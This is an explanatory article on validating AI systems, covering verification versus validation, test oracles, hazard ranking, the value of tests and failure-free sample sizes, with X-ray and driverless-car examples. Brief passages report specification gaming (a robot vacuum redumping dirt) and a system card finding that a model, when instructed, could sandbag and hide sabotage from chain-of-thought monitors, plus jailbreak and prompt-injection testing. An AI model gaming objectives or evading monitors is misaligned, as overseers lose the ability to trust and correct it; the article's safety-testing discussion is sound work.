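# Validating AI systems: what to test, what to leave untested, and how to test

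## What validation is and why AI makes it harder

Validating an AI system means finding out whether it is fit for its intended use. A hospital that buys software to flag strokes on brain scans wants to know whether the software works on the hospital's own scanners and patients, and whether it flags strokes early enough for the doctors on duty to act. Much of the evidence comes from testing, which means running the system on chosen inputs and judging the outputs. User interviews, data inspection and mathematical proof can provide more.

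Validation comes from software engineering, whose standards bodies began to standardize its terms in the 1980s. For AI, the terms are not yet settled. In August 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* and invited comments on several topics, including what "testing", "evaluation", "verification" and "validation" should mean.

### Building the product right, building the right product

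Verification checks that a system meets the written specification of what it must do. Validation checks that the system is fit for its intended use, including where the specification is incomplete or wrong. The usual way to distinguish them goes back to the software engineer Barry Boehm, who in 1984 expressed the difference as two questions. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives these as "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

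A robot vacuum cleaner shows how a system can pass one check and fail the other. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) takes the example from an AI textbook. The robot's specification is to clean up as much dirt as possible, and the robot can empty its own dust container. So it dumps the dirt on the floor, vacuums it up, and dumps it again. This meets the specification because the amount of dirt collected keeps rising, but the floor never gets clean. The requirement should have been about the state of the floor. The statistician David Hand recalls a game-playing system whose main objective was not to lose, and which killed itself on level 1 because it could then never lose on level 2.

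Russell and his co-authors also give the general form of a verification result: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. A verified system can still disappoint if φ is false, as when designers assumed hard floors and the customer has a deep carpet, or if ψ was the wrong requirement, as with the dumped dirt. A proof can't rule out a wrong ψ, since nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check it against. Someone has to observe the system in the setting where people will use it and judge whether its behaviour is desirable.

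Validation depends on knowledge that the builder may not have. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) points out that a supplier can verify a system against a client's specification, whereas validation requires knowing the use case, the context and the needs of the organisation using the system. With AI, knowledge of the system and knowledge of its use tend to be held by different firms. The developer of a language model knows how it built the model but rarely sees what resellers and their customers do with it, while a clinic that buys from a reseller knows what it needs but little about how the model works.

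### Other things people call validation

Machine-learning developers also use "validation" for a step in building a model. They commonly split their data into three sets. The model learns from the training set, the developers use the validation set to compare candidate versions and pick settings such as how long to train, and they hold back the test set until the end. Because they choose the version that does best on the validation set, its score there tends to overstate how well it will do on new data. "The model reached high accuracy in validation" may therefore mean only that the model scored well on the data used to tune it.

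*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, addresses this confusion. It advises manufacturers not to call training and tuning "validation" when they apply to market a device. It uses the word in the engineering sense, for objective evidence that a device can consistently fulfil the requirements of a specific intended use.

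Medical researchers also use the term external validation, which means testing a finished prediction model on patients from outside the data used to develop it, such as patients from another hospital, another country or a later year. If a team develops a model in Leeds to predict which patients will return to hospital within a month, testing it on patients in Lyon is external validation. This gives much better evidence of fitness for use than a validation-set score, but it covers only part of the question. Even if the predictions are accurate in Lyon, nurses there may ignore them, or the ward may not have the beds or staff to act on them.

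### One test, from input to verdict

In *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts*, Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues (2021) match software testing terms to AI terms, with a classifier that recognises German traffic signs as the example. A single test of such a classifier might go like this.

The input is a photograph of a stop sign. The conditions are the circumstances of the test, here a German road, daylight, a clean lens and the type of camera that the car will carry. The classifier's output is the name of a sign. An oracle is whatever decides whether the output passes. Here it is a label that a person attached to the photograph beforehand, but in other tests it may be a rule, a measured outcome, an expert or another AI model (called a grader). Comparing the output with the label gives the verdict, which is a pass for "stop" and a failure for any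 other sign, such as "give way".

In ordinary software, testers write the conditions into each test case. Jöckel and colleagues observe that AI testers usually leave them implicit, assuming that the inputs come from the circumstances the system is meant for. That assumption can easily be wrong. For example, if a team took all its photographs between May and September, every test has the unwritten condition that there is no snow.

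A system's conditions of use are the users, inputs, places and circumstances it is meant for. Makers of automated vehicles call theirs the operational design domain, or ODD. The usage distribution describes how often each kind of situation within those conditions occurs in real use. Coverage is the share of a defined list of situations, or of a program's parts, that the tests have exercised. Suppose the sign-recognition team lists four things that can spoil a picture: rain, darkness, a dirty lens and snow on the sign. If its test photographs include all but snow, its coverage of that list is three quarters. That figure doesn't account for conditions missing from the list, such as fog.

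Designing tests for coverage gives different tests than sampling from the usage distribution. A coverage list counts snow and darkness once each, although it gets dark every night. A random sample of real driving weights each condition by its frequency, but may by chance include no snow-covered signs. The usage distribution also affects the failure rate, meaning failures per use, hour or mile under stated conditions. The same car with the same software can have different failure rates in Sicily and northern Norway.

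The decision to accept or reject a system after testing can be wrong in two ways. False acceptance means passing a system that should have failed. For example, a car's sign classifier might get every summer photograph in the test right but be unable to read snowy signs in winter. False rejection means failing a system that should have passed, which can happen when the labels are wrong or when the test contains tasks that no system could do, such as reading a sign that faces away from the camera. A stricter pass mark lowers the risk of false acceptance but raises the risk of false rejection, so reducing both at once requires better tests.

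### What testers of ordinary software can lean on

All of these terms apply to any program, but AI changes how much testers can learn from each test. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) attributes people's trust in traditional systems to evidence from established engineering methods. It contrasts those systems with AI systems, which learn from data and which no designer fully defines. Testers of ordinary software rely, often without noticing, on several advantages of designed systems. Even ordinary programs have these advantages only imperfectly, and learned systems mostly lack them.

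One reason AI is harder to validate is that its desired behaviour is hard to specify in full. For a navigation program that finds the next petrol station, an engineer can define the correct answer for every possible input as the station on the map with the shortest route from the current location. But nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are a stop sign, so developers collect labelled examples and a learning algorithm derives a model from them. The desired behaviour is then explicit only for those examples, and requirements become probabilistic. Jöckel and colleagues give the example of requiring a classifier to detect stop signs correctly with a probability of 91%, which doesn't specify which signs it may miss.

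AI also makes it less clear where to look for mistakes. Seca (2021) notes in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* that a learning algorithm can be free of bugs while the model it produces still behaves wrongly. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) lists three places where bugs can occur: the data, the learning program and the underlying software framework. For example, if every training photograph of a stop sign also shows a junction, the model may learn to recognise junctions instead, and no review of the code will reveal it.

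Testing also relies on knowing the right answer, which is harder for many AI tasks. Someone testing a payroll program can work out an employee's tax by hand and compare. But a label on a photograph is a person's opinion, and two people may disagree about a sign half hidden by a branch. Jöckel and colleagues mention the harder case of deciding whether a cancer therapy succeeded, which can be known only by observing a complex process. When a language model summarises a letter, many different summaries could be good, so developers have come up with several ways to judge outputs without a single correct answer.

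Ordinary software can have this problem too. Elaine Weyuker wrote about "non-testable" programs in 1982 and considered a workaround called the pseudo-oracle, which means running several systems that satisfy the same specification on the same inputs and seeing where they disagree. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) objects that this multiplies the cost and that separate implementations can contain the same errors, citing 1986 work by Knight and Leveson. Agreement between versions is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right. The paper also notes that when a system keeps learning, its output for the same input can change over time. Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so two runs on the same input may differ.

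Branches in ordinary code correspond to behaviours, which also helps testers. A shop's program that charges €5 for delivery unless the order exceeds €50 has one branch for each rule. If a tester has tried only small orders, a coverage tool will show that the free-delivery line never ran. A typical neural network, however, is a long series of arithmetic steps with a very large number of learned values. It runs the same code on every photograph, so one picture of a stop sign may execute every line. The literature review *Software engineering for artificial intelligence and machine learning software* (2020) reports that techniques for raising this kind of structural coverage are not very useful for deep learning, which uses networks with many layers. Researchers have tried substitutes, such as counting how many of a network's units respond above a set level.

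Testers also use one input to represent similar ones. If a cinema sells half-price tickets to people under 18, a tester tries 17 and 18, and perhaps 10 and 40. The program's output changes abruptly between 17 and 18, but the code shows where. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described this reasoning in *On the reliability of programs*: one studies the internal structure until one is convinced that, if certain cases work, "all others must work as well." With a trained classifier, altering a photograph too slightly for a person to notice may change the answer from "stop" to something else, and no line of code shows where that happens. Classifying one frame of a video correctly is therefore weak evidence that the system will classify the next one correctly.

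Finally, repairs to ordinary software can stay local. When the tax rate changes, a programmer edits one line of the payroll program, and the tester focuses on what depends on it. Dijkstra wanted programs built so that a change would affect only well-isolated parts of the text. According to Jöckel and colleagues, a trained model has no equivalent of a fault that someone could locate and fix. If a model misreads snow-covered signs, developers might add snowy photographs and train it again. Training can shift any of the learned values, so the new model may also read speed-limit signs differently in full sunshine. Jöckel and colleagues therefore call for a new test dataset with each new model, because developers could otherwise exploit what they had learned about the old dataset.

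### Why passing tests cannot prove that failures are absent

Even with those advantages, testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent, as Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming*. His example was a computer at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, and testing them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so its users needed every one to be correct. Testing only a sample could miss whole classes of critical cases.

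Dijkstra's line is a little too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testing does establish correctness when the inputs are few enough to try every one. For larger input sets, Dijkstra proposed reasoning from the program's structure instead of treating it as a black box, so that a few tests plus an argument would cover the rest.

Neither approach works well for a learned system. A colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take 256³⁰⁷² different forms. That number has more than 7,000 digits, against 17 for the multiplier, and each picture would need an oracle. Reasoning from structure is also difficult, as NIST considers formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) generally out of reach for large models. If the test inputs resemble those of real use, however,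 a run without failures still shows that the failure rate is unlikely to be above a certain level.

The other half of Dijkstra's line, that testing can show the presence of bugs, is also less straightforward for AI systems. A single wrong product proves that a multiplier is faulty, but a single misread stop sign does not breach a requirement of 91%. Before counting the misread sign as an error, somebody should check that the photograph was labelled correctly. If it was, the classifier has certainly failed on that photograph. How much this counts against the system depends on how often similar scenes occur on the road and on what the car does when the classifier gets one wrong.

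## Choosing what to test and recording what is left out

Before running any tests, testers can estimate how often a mistake is likely to occur and how much harm it would do, and use the estimates to decide which tests to run. The work usually goes in this order:

1. State the claim that the tests must support.
2. Write down the conditions of use.
3. List the hazards, meaning the ways the system could lead to harm.
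4. Rank the hazards by likelihood and severity.
5. Choose a treatment for each: test it, analyse or prove it, forbid the use that causes it, guard against it with a monitor, or watch for it after release.

### The claim and the conditions of use

Suppose ten hospitals want to use a tool that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. A lung collapses when air gets into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and a severe collapse can kill quickly. Together the hospitals take 500 chest X-rays a day, of which 10 (2%) show a collapsed lung. A radiologist still reads every image, but the tool moves flagged images to the front of the queue.

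"The tool is accurate" is a poor claim to test, because a tool that never flagged anything would be right about 98% of the images while missing every collapsed lung. The team needs one claim about the share of collapsed lungs that the tool flags and another about the share of other images that it wrongly flags. If it flagged one in ten of the other images, radiologists would get 49 false flags a day against at most 10 true ones. The team can test both claims on stored images. But the hospitals are buying the tool to get help to patients with a collapsed lung sooner, and testing whether it does so requires evidence from radiologists at work. The hospitals should set the figure they require for each claim before they see any results.

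Next the team lists eight conditions of use: the hospital (10 possibilities), the make of scanner (4), the patient's age band (4), posture (3: standing, sitting or lying down), body-size band (3), image quality (3), sex (2), and whether a chest tube is present (2). Doctors insert a chest tube to drain the leaked air, so a tube on the image often means treatment has already begun.

Multiplying these numbers gives 17,280 combinations. With 10 collapsed lungs a day, the hospitals would need 1,728 days, or nearly five years, to see one in every combination, even if no combination came up twice. Many would come up repeatedly, and others may not exist, since a hospital may own only one make of scanner. The eight conditions also leave out many others, such as earlier lung surgery. The team therefore can't test everything, but it can use a list of hazards to choose what to test.

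### Listing hazards, including unknown ones

The international technical specification *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, 2025) makes risk the main basis for choosing tests, and defines risk as the probability of a negative event combined with its severity. To find risks, a team can go through a checklist of quality characteristics or through the parts of the system. ISO/IEC group these parts into development and operational processes, the AI's functions, the model, the data, the inputs and the outputs.

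Going through the X-ray tool this way reveals hazards that a test of the model alone would miss. The training data may contain wrong labels. An input image may cut off the top of a lung, where air often collects when a patient stands. The model may have learned to recognise chest tubes, because many of its training images of collapsed lungs showed one. The software may attach a flag to the wrong patient's image. Ward staff may come to treat the lack of a flag as an all-clear.

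Failing to meet stakeholders' requirements is itself a major risk for most projects, so ISO/IEC reject the choice some people see between testing against requirements and testing against risks. People can also use requirements to find hazards, by asking of each one what would happen if the system didn't meet it.

No team will think of everything, and the car industry has a standard that takes this into account. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality". It is about harm that occurs although no part has broken, for example when a camera works as designed but low sun hides a pedestrian. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous, which gives four groups. For the X-ray tool, they might look like this:

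| | Safe | Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | A clear image of a standing patient, on which the tool has done well in tests | A blurred image of a patient lying down, on which the tool often misses the air |
| Unknown | A new type of hospital gown that makes no difference to the result | A fold of skin that looks like the edge of a lung, if nobody on the team has thought of it |

Engineers want to shrink both groups of unsafe scenarios. For a known unsafe scenario, they can change the design or restrict the use, and then test whether the change worked. An unknown one has to be discovered first. Someone might find the skin fold problem by searching for failures, running the tool on a large sample of real images, or asking a radiologist who has been fooled by a skin fold. Finding it adds to the list of known hazards without making the tool any worse, so a long list can be a sign of careful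 work.

The four groups are a way of thinking, and nobody can measure the size of the bottom row. "Safe" is a matter of degree, since the tool will sometimes be wrong even on clear images. The division is still useful for planning because it shows that tests drawn only from a list of hazards can't reach anything in the bottom row, so part of the effort has to go into tests that don't start from the list.

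### Ranking hazards and choosing treatments

For each hazard, the team estimates how severe the consequences would be and how likely they are. ISO/IEC suggest basing likelihood on things like the quality of the requirements, the abilities of the staff, the complexity of the system and past experience. Many teams score both from 1 to 5 and multiply. The X-ray team might end up with this:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Main treatment |
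| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tool misses collapsed lungs in patients lying down | 4 | 5 | 20 | Test |
| Staff treat the lack of a flag as an all-clear | 4 | 4 | 16 | Forbid the use |
| The tool responds to chest tubes and misses untreated patients | 3 | 5 | 15 | Test |
| The image is too blurred or badly cropped to judge | 4 | 3 | 12 | Guard with a monitor |
| A scanner update changes the images and the tool gets worse | 3 | 4 | 12 | Watch after release |
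| The software attaches a flag to the wrong patient's image | 1 | 5 | 5 | Analyse or prove |

Such scores are quick to produce but hide large differences in frequency. Suppose 30% of the collapsed lungs, or three a day, are in patients lying down, and the tool misses a third of them. It then misses one patient a day. If the software attaches a flag to the wrong image once in 100,000 images, that happens about once in 200 days. With scores of 4 and 1, the first hazard appears four times as likely as the second, but by these estimates it is 200 times as frequent. A team that can guess at a frequency should write it down.

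The score helps determine how much effort a hazard deserves, but how to treat the hazard depends more on what kind of evidence or protection is available.

Testing works well when the team can collect enough cases with reliable answers. When a patient lies down, the leaked air rises to the front of the chest, where it is harder to see on an image taken from the front. The hospitals' archives contain plenty of such images, so the team can test this hazard at more than one level. ISO/IEC add data quality testing and model testing to the usual levels of software testing. The team could first check whether the training data includes enough patients lying down, then measure how many collapsed lungs the model finds in such patients, and finally have radiologists try the complete tool. For chest tubes, the team could compare the results on collapsed lungs with and without a tube.

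Analysis or proof suits parts of the system that follow exact rules. For example, ordinary code attaches the flags, and the patient number on each flag must match the one on the image. A programmer can write down this rule, then review the code or prove that it always follows the rule. Testing would be a weak way to rule out mismatches. If one occurs in every 100,000 images, the hospitals could run the tool for months without seeing it.

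Forbidding a use is easy, but the ban only works if someone enforces it. A line in the manual telling staff not to rely on a missing flag probably won't change much on a busy night. The hospitals could instead set up their software so that no image leaves the queue until a radiologist has signed a report. A ban can also apply to only some users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that use the same underlying language model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in those fields have to apply to use Mythos.

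A monitor makes sense when software can detect the problem during use and the system has a safe fallback. Here a quality check could catch a blurred image and leave it in the ordinary queue, with a note that the tool has not assessed it. *Systematic Literature Review of Validation Methods for AI Systems* (Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues, 2021) covered 90 papers on practical AI systems and found several such protections, including failure monitors, voting between components, and restrictions on inputs and outputs. Only a few of the papers reported using any of these protections after deployment. Methods for judging a system beforehand, which were trials, simulations, tests centred on the model, and expert opinion, were far more common.

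Some hazards can't be tested before release because their cause doesn't exist yet. For example, nobody knows how next year's scanner update will affect the images. The hospitals can compare the tool's flags with the radiologists' reports each month, and ISO/IEC call it essential to repeat the original model tests periodically. Relying on monitoring is reasonable if the harm builds up slowly enough for someone to step in, but it is a bad choice if the first failure would be fatal and there is no other safeguard.

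Treatments can also create hazards. Suppose the quality check mostly rejects images of very large patients, because their X-rays tend to be less clear. Those patients then lose the benefit of the tool, so the check reduces the risk of wrong answers but creates a risk of unequal care. The team should go through the list again after choosing treatments.

ISO/IEC also mention options that involve no testing, such as accepting a risk, transferring it to someone else (typically through insurance) or preparing a contingency plan. None of these makes a failure less likely, so a team that uses them still has to describe what may go wrong and who would bear the consequences.

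### What one test is worth

When two tests compete for the same budget, a rough calculation can help. For the chest tube test, suppose the team believes there is a 5% chance that the tool has a serious form of this fault, and an 80% chance that the test would find the fault if it is there. If the fault reached the hospitals, it would cause a loss of 200 units, where a unit might be €1,000. The test costs 2 units.

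Without the test, the expected loss is 0.05 × 200 = 10 units. With it, the fault gets through only if it exists and the test misses it, so the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.20 × 200 = 2 units. The test is therefore worth the difference:

0.05 × 0.80 × 200 = 8 units

The test's expected benefit is 8, four times its cost of 2, for a net gain of 6. The test would break even if the chance of a fault were 1.25%, since 0.0125 × 0.80 × 200 = 2.

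The break-even point is often more useful than the answer, because the 5% is usually a guess. If everyone on the team agrees that the chance is well above 1.25%, it doesn't matter whether it is 4% or 9%. If their guesses range from 0.5% to 5%, the calculation can't settle the decision, and they should find out more first, perhaps by looking at 20 images.

A second test is worth less than the first. If the tool passes the first test, the chance that it has the fault falls from 5% to about 1% (0.01 ÷ 0.96). Repeating the test would then be worth roughly 1.7 units, less than it costs. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the second test has an 80% chance of finding a fault the first one missed. If both use images from the same archive, they will tend to miss the same faults. A team that adds up the individual values of ten similar tests will badly overestimate their combined value.

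The calculation also assumes that somebody acts on the result, and that the repair is free and works. A fault that the company finds but ships anyway still causes the full loss. A test can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly reported a fault in 10% of sound tools, and each false alarm cost 20 units in delays, false alarms would reduce the net gain by 0.95 × 0.10 × 20 = 1.9 units, to about 4.

The test's value also depends on whose loss goes into the formula. Patients would bear most of the harm from a missed collapsed lung. If the developer expected to pay only 20 of the 200 units, the test would be worth 0.8 units to the developer, who would have no financial reason to run it. The other treatments also change this value. If monthly checks after release would catch the fault early enough to limit the loss to 50 units, the test would be worth exactly what it costs. Feedback can therefore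 replace some advance testing, but only if the monthly checks happen.

Such estimates mislead most when the hazard is a rare disaster. A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a million units has the same expected loss, 10 units, as the chest-tube fault. But nobody can judge by intuition whether a chance is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000, and the difference changes the value of a test tenfold. For these hazards it is safer to ask whether the organisation could accept the worst outcome. If it couldn't, it should forbid the use or add a protection that doesn't depend on the estimate.

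### What one system card covers

A company that releases a large language model usually publishes a system card, which describes the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. The model's conditions of use are much harder to write down than those of an X-ray tool, because people use it for almost anything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September and updated several times that month, is a good example of how a developer chooses what to test when the uses are so varied.

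OpenAI tested for hazards including help with harmful requests, unsafe responses in conversations about self-harm or violence, and content unsuitable for users under 18. It also tested for needless refusals of harmless requests, which safety testers can easily forget. Other tests covered jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads while working, such as a web page), and destructive actions on workplace computers. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

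OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in OpenAI's own framework. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. More tests would not have reduced this hazard. In response to the finding, the company tightened internal access to the model and added monitoring of its tool use, both internally and for customers.

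OpenAI dropped two older sets of prompt-injection tests because recent models had saturated them, meaning that the scores were too close to the maximum to tell models apart. Saturation is a good reason to drop a test from a comparison of models, but a weaker reason to drop it from a safety check, because a new model could still fail where its predecessors passed. OpenAI does keep checking that old jailbreaks no longer work. The replacement tests for prompt injection may soon be saturated too. The model's success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79% on hidden instructions in outside material, and reached 99.99% on attempts by users to override higher-priority instructions.

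The main jailbreak tests also left out the safeguards that surround the model in the product, such as classifiers that look for harmful content. OpenAI ran its safety tests this way to make sure the model's own behaviour is good enough, and notes that the jailbreak results therefore measure only one layer of protection. This is a cautious way to test for misuse, since the complete product should be harder to attack, but the tests don't measure how much harder. A few tests did include surrounding protections, including those for users under 18.

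The tests also don't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI built many of them from difficult conversations that earlier models had handled poorly, and it warns against treating the error rates as typical of real traffic. The results show that GPT-6 Astra does better than GPT-5.6 Sol on hard cases, but not how often a user will get an unsafe answer. OpenAI relies on monitoring the same categories after launch to find that out.

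The monitors also have weaknesses. They rely partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. When testers told GPT-6 Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being caught, and could sometimes hide sabotage. These tests show what the model can do when instructed, but they are weak evidence of how often it would do so unprompted. Still, anyone who relies on a monitor to catch a hazard has to list the monitor's failure as a hazard too.

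Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The warning is in the section on alignment, which covers whether the model behaves as its developers intend. On 22 September the company corrected its results on a set of health questions because it had set up the earlier tests wrongly. These changes are to the company's credit, and the dated list of them lets readers see which version of the results they relied on. But the omissions are scattered through the card, each next to the test it limits, so a buyer who wants to know what nobody has tested must collect them.

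### An honest record of omissions

A list of what is left untested should exist from the start. In *Statement 26* of its guidance for agencies that use AI, the Australian government acknowledges that full test coverage may not be achievable. It recommends tracing test cases to requirements, design and risks to find gaps, and documenting why testers chose particular real-world cases. A simple way to record gaps is a table with a row for every hazard and a column for every treatment. An empty row means that someone has either accepted the hazard or forgotten it, and the record should make clear which.

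For the X-ray tool, one entry might read:

> We did not test the tool on patients who have had a lung removed. The ten hospitals' archives contain only three images of a collapsed lung in such patients. Two radiologists guess that one such case will occur every two years. A miss could be fatal, because the patient has no second lung. The software checks the surgical record and sends these patients' images straight to a radiologist. This will not work for patients whose operation is missing from the record. The medical directors accepted the remaining risk on 3 March for version 2.1. We will reconsider if a miss occurs, we obtain 20 more images, or the model changes.

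The entry gives the reason for the omission, a lack of images, instead of just saying "out of scope". It also labels the frequency as a guess and names who made it, so that someone with better information can correct it. The sentence about missing surgical records matters because a protection often covers less than its name suggests. The medical directors accepted the risk for one version only, so an update requires a new decision.

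A record should also include the result that would have changed the decision. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's system card for those models, notes that the card's biology section leaves this out. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the company's next threshold for biological risk, but asks what higher number would have crossed it. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the company applied a rule or made a judgement after seeing the results.

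The record can't list unknown hazards, but it can describe how the team looked for them. For example, the team might record that two radiologists spent three days trying to fool the tool with images from their own hospital and found four new kinds of error, the last on the final afternoon. If the team was still finding new kinds of error when it stopped, there are probably more to find.

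## How many tests are enough

The X-ray team has decided to test whether the tool finds collapsed lungs, and must now choose how many images to use. Suppose the hospitals want a long-run miss rate below 1%, meaning the tool would miss fewer than one in 100 collapsed lungs. The simplest plan is to run the tool on a set of images that all show a collapsed lung, and accept it only if it flags every one.

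### What a run without failures shows

Let p be the tool's true miss rate. The tool flags any one collapsed lung with probability 1 − p. If the images are independent, it flags n collapsed lungs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a tool that misses 1% and a test of 100 images, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. A tool that just fails the requirement would therefore pass more than a third of the time. If the hospitals want that chance to be at most 5%, they need

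0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.07, so the test needs 299 images. If the tool flags them all, the team can claim a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the test would need 459 images.

If a system has zero failures in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. The exact limit is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and the approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small and ln 0.05 is close to −3. Thirty trials without a failure give a limit of about 10%, and 3,000 give about 0.1%.

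The ten hospitals together see 10 collapsed lungs a day, so collecting 299 images of them would take about 30 days, or less if the team draws on the archives. The claim about false flags is quicker to test, since 490 of each day's images show no collapsed lung.

"95% confidence" means that a tool at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. People often misread it as a 95% chance that a tool which passed is good enough, but that chance also depends on how many bad tools there are. Suppose 100 companies offer tools, of which 90 miss 1% of collapsed lungs and 10 miss 0.1%. On average, between four and five of the 90 would pass, along with about seven of the 10, so more than a third of the tools that passed would be bad.

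### Ten hospitals, ten claims

A test on images from all ten hospitals supports a claim only about the ten combined. Suppose the tool finds every collapsed lung in nine hospitals but misses 5% in the tenth, which has an old scanner. The combined miss rate is 0.5%, so the claim is true, but the miss rate at the tenth hospital is five times the 1% limit. Only about 30 of the 299 images come from that hospital, and the tool has about a one-in-five chance of flagging all 30.

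The team needs 299 images of collapsed lungs from each hospital to claim a miss rate below 1% there. A hospital sees about one collapsed lung a day, so that takes about 299 days of use.

Even this isn't enough if the team wants to be 95% confident of all ten claims together. If the tool missed 1% everywhere, it would have a 5% chance of wrongly passing each hospital's test, and about a 40% chance of wrongly passing at least one. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by the number of claims. Each test then has to meet 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.005, which takes 528 images per hospital, or nearly a year and a half of use.

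Such a plan would reject almost any tool. A tool that missed one collapsed lung in 1,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, would read all 5,280 images without a miss about once in 200 attempts. The hospitals could instead set a limit of 1% for all ten combined and a looser limit, such as 5%, for each hospital. The looser limit requires 104 images per hospital, but a tool that missed one in 1,000 would still have only a 35% chance of reading all 1,040 without a miss.

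### Allowing a few misses

The single 299-image test can also reject a tool that meets the limit. A tool with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has a probability of 0.995²⁹⁹, or 22%, of flagging all 299 images, so the test would wrongly reject it 78% of the time.

A fairer plan allows a few misses but uses more images to compensate. For each number of allowed misses, the team finds the smallest number of images for which a tool that misses 1% would pass at most 5% of the time.

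| Misses allowed | Images needed | Days of use, all hospitals | Chance that a tool missing 0.5% passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 | 30 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 47 | 32% |
| 3 | 773 | 77 | 46% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 105 | 57% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 169 | 77% |

A test that gives a tool twice as good as required a 77% chance of passing therefore needs more than five times as many images as the zero-miss test. Much better tools don't need such a long test. A tool that missed 0.1% would pass the zero-miss test 74% of the time and the one-miss test 92% of the time. Before choosing a row, the team should therefore ask the developer how good they think the tool is.

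The team also has to choose the row before testing. Suppose it starts with 299 images, sees one miss, and decides to continue to 473 and accept the tool if there are no more misses. The tool has then had two chances to pass, so a tool that misses 1% would get through about 7.6% of the time, instead of the 5% under the one-miss plan.

### How far a driverless car must drive

When failures are rare, the same arithmetic gives a very large number of tests. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove themselves as safe as human drivers. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. If each mile counts as a trial, the failure-free formula shows that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to give 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A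 fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes even longer. Suppose they cause 20% fewer deaths per mile. Over about 5 billion miles, one would expect 54 deaths with human drivers and 43 with the cars. Chance alone typically moves a count of 43 up or down by its square root, which is between six and seven. The gap of 11 is 1.645 times that, just enough for 95% confidence. But about half the time the cars would have more than 43 deaths, and the test would not show the improvement. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an 80% chance of detecting it would require the fleet to drive more than 11 billion miles, which would take 518 years.

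RAND's imagined fleet of 100 cars was larger than any that existed at the time. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had counted over 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. Fraga (2026), in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*, reported in late October that the total had passed 300 million. FutureSearch puts Waymo's pace at 6 million miles a week by 24 November, about 14 times that of RAND's fleet.

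Waymo has passed 275 million miles, but that distance supports the claim only if nobody died. Its published comparison counts fatal crashes together with those that caused serious injury, so it doesn't show whether anyone did. According to Waymo, its cars had 95% fewer of these crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 55 fewer, which implies that Waymo's cars had about three. If one person had died, supporting the same claim would take 435 million miles, and with two deaths it would take 578 million.

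At 6 million miles a week, Waymo would need about another 15 years to reach 5 billion miles. But that requirement depends heavily on the assumed 20% improvement. If the cars caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, a test of 578 million miles that allowed up to two deaths would have about an 87% chance of showing they were safer. Waymo could drive the rest of those miles in less than a year. An improvement of that size is plausible, since Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury, but nobody has shown it for deaths.

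Other companies have much less evidence. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla's robotaxis had driven just over 10 million miles by early December, though it was unclear whether that included miles with a human supervisor. Supervised miles count for less, because the supervisor may have prevented a crash.

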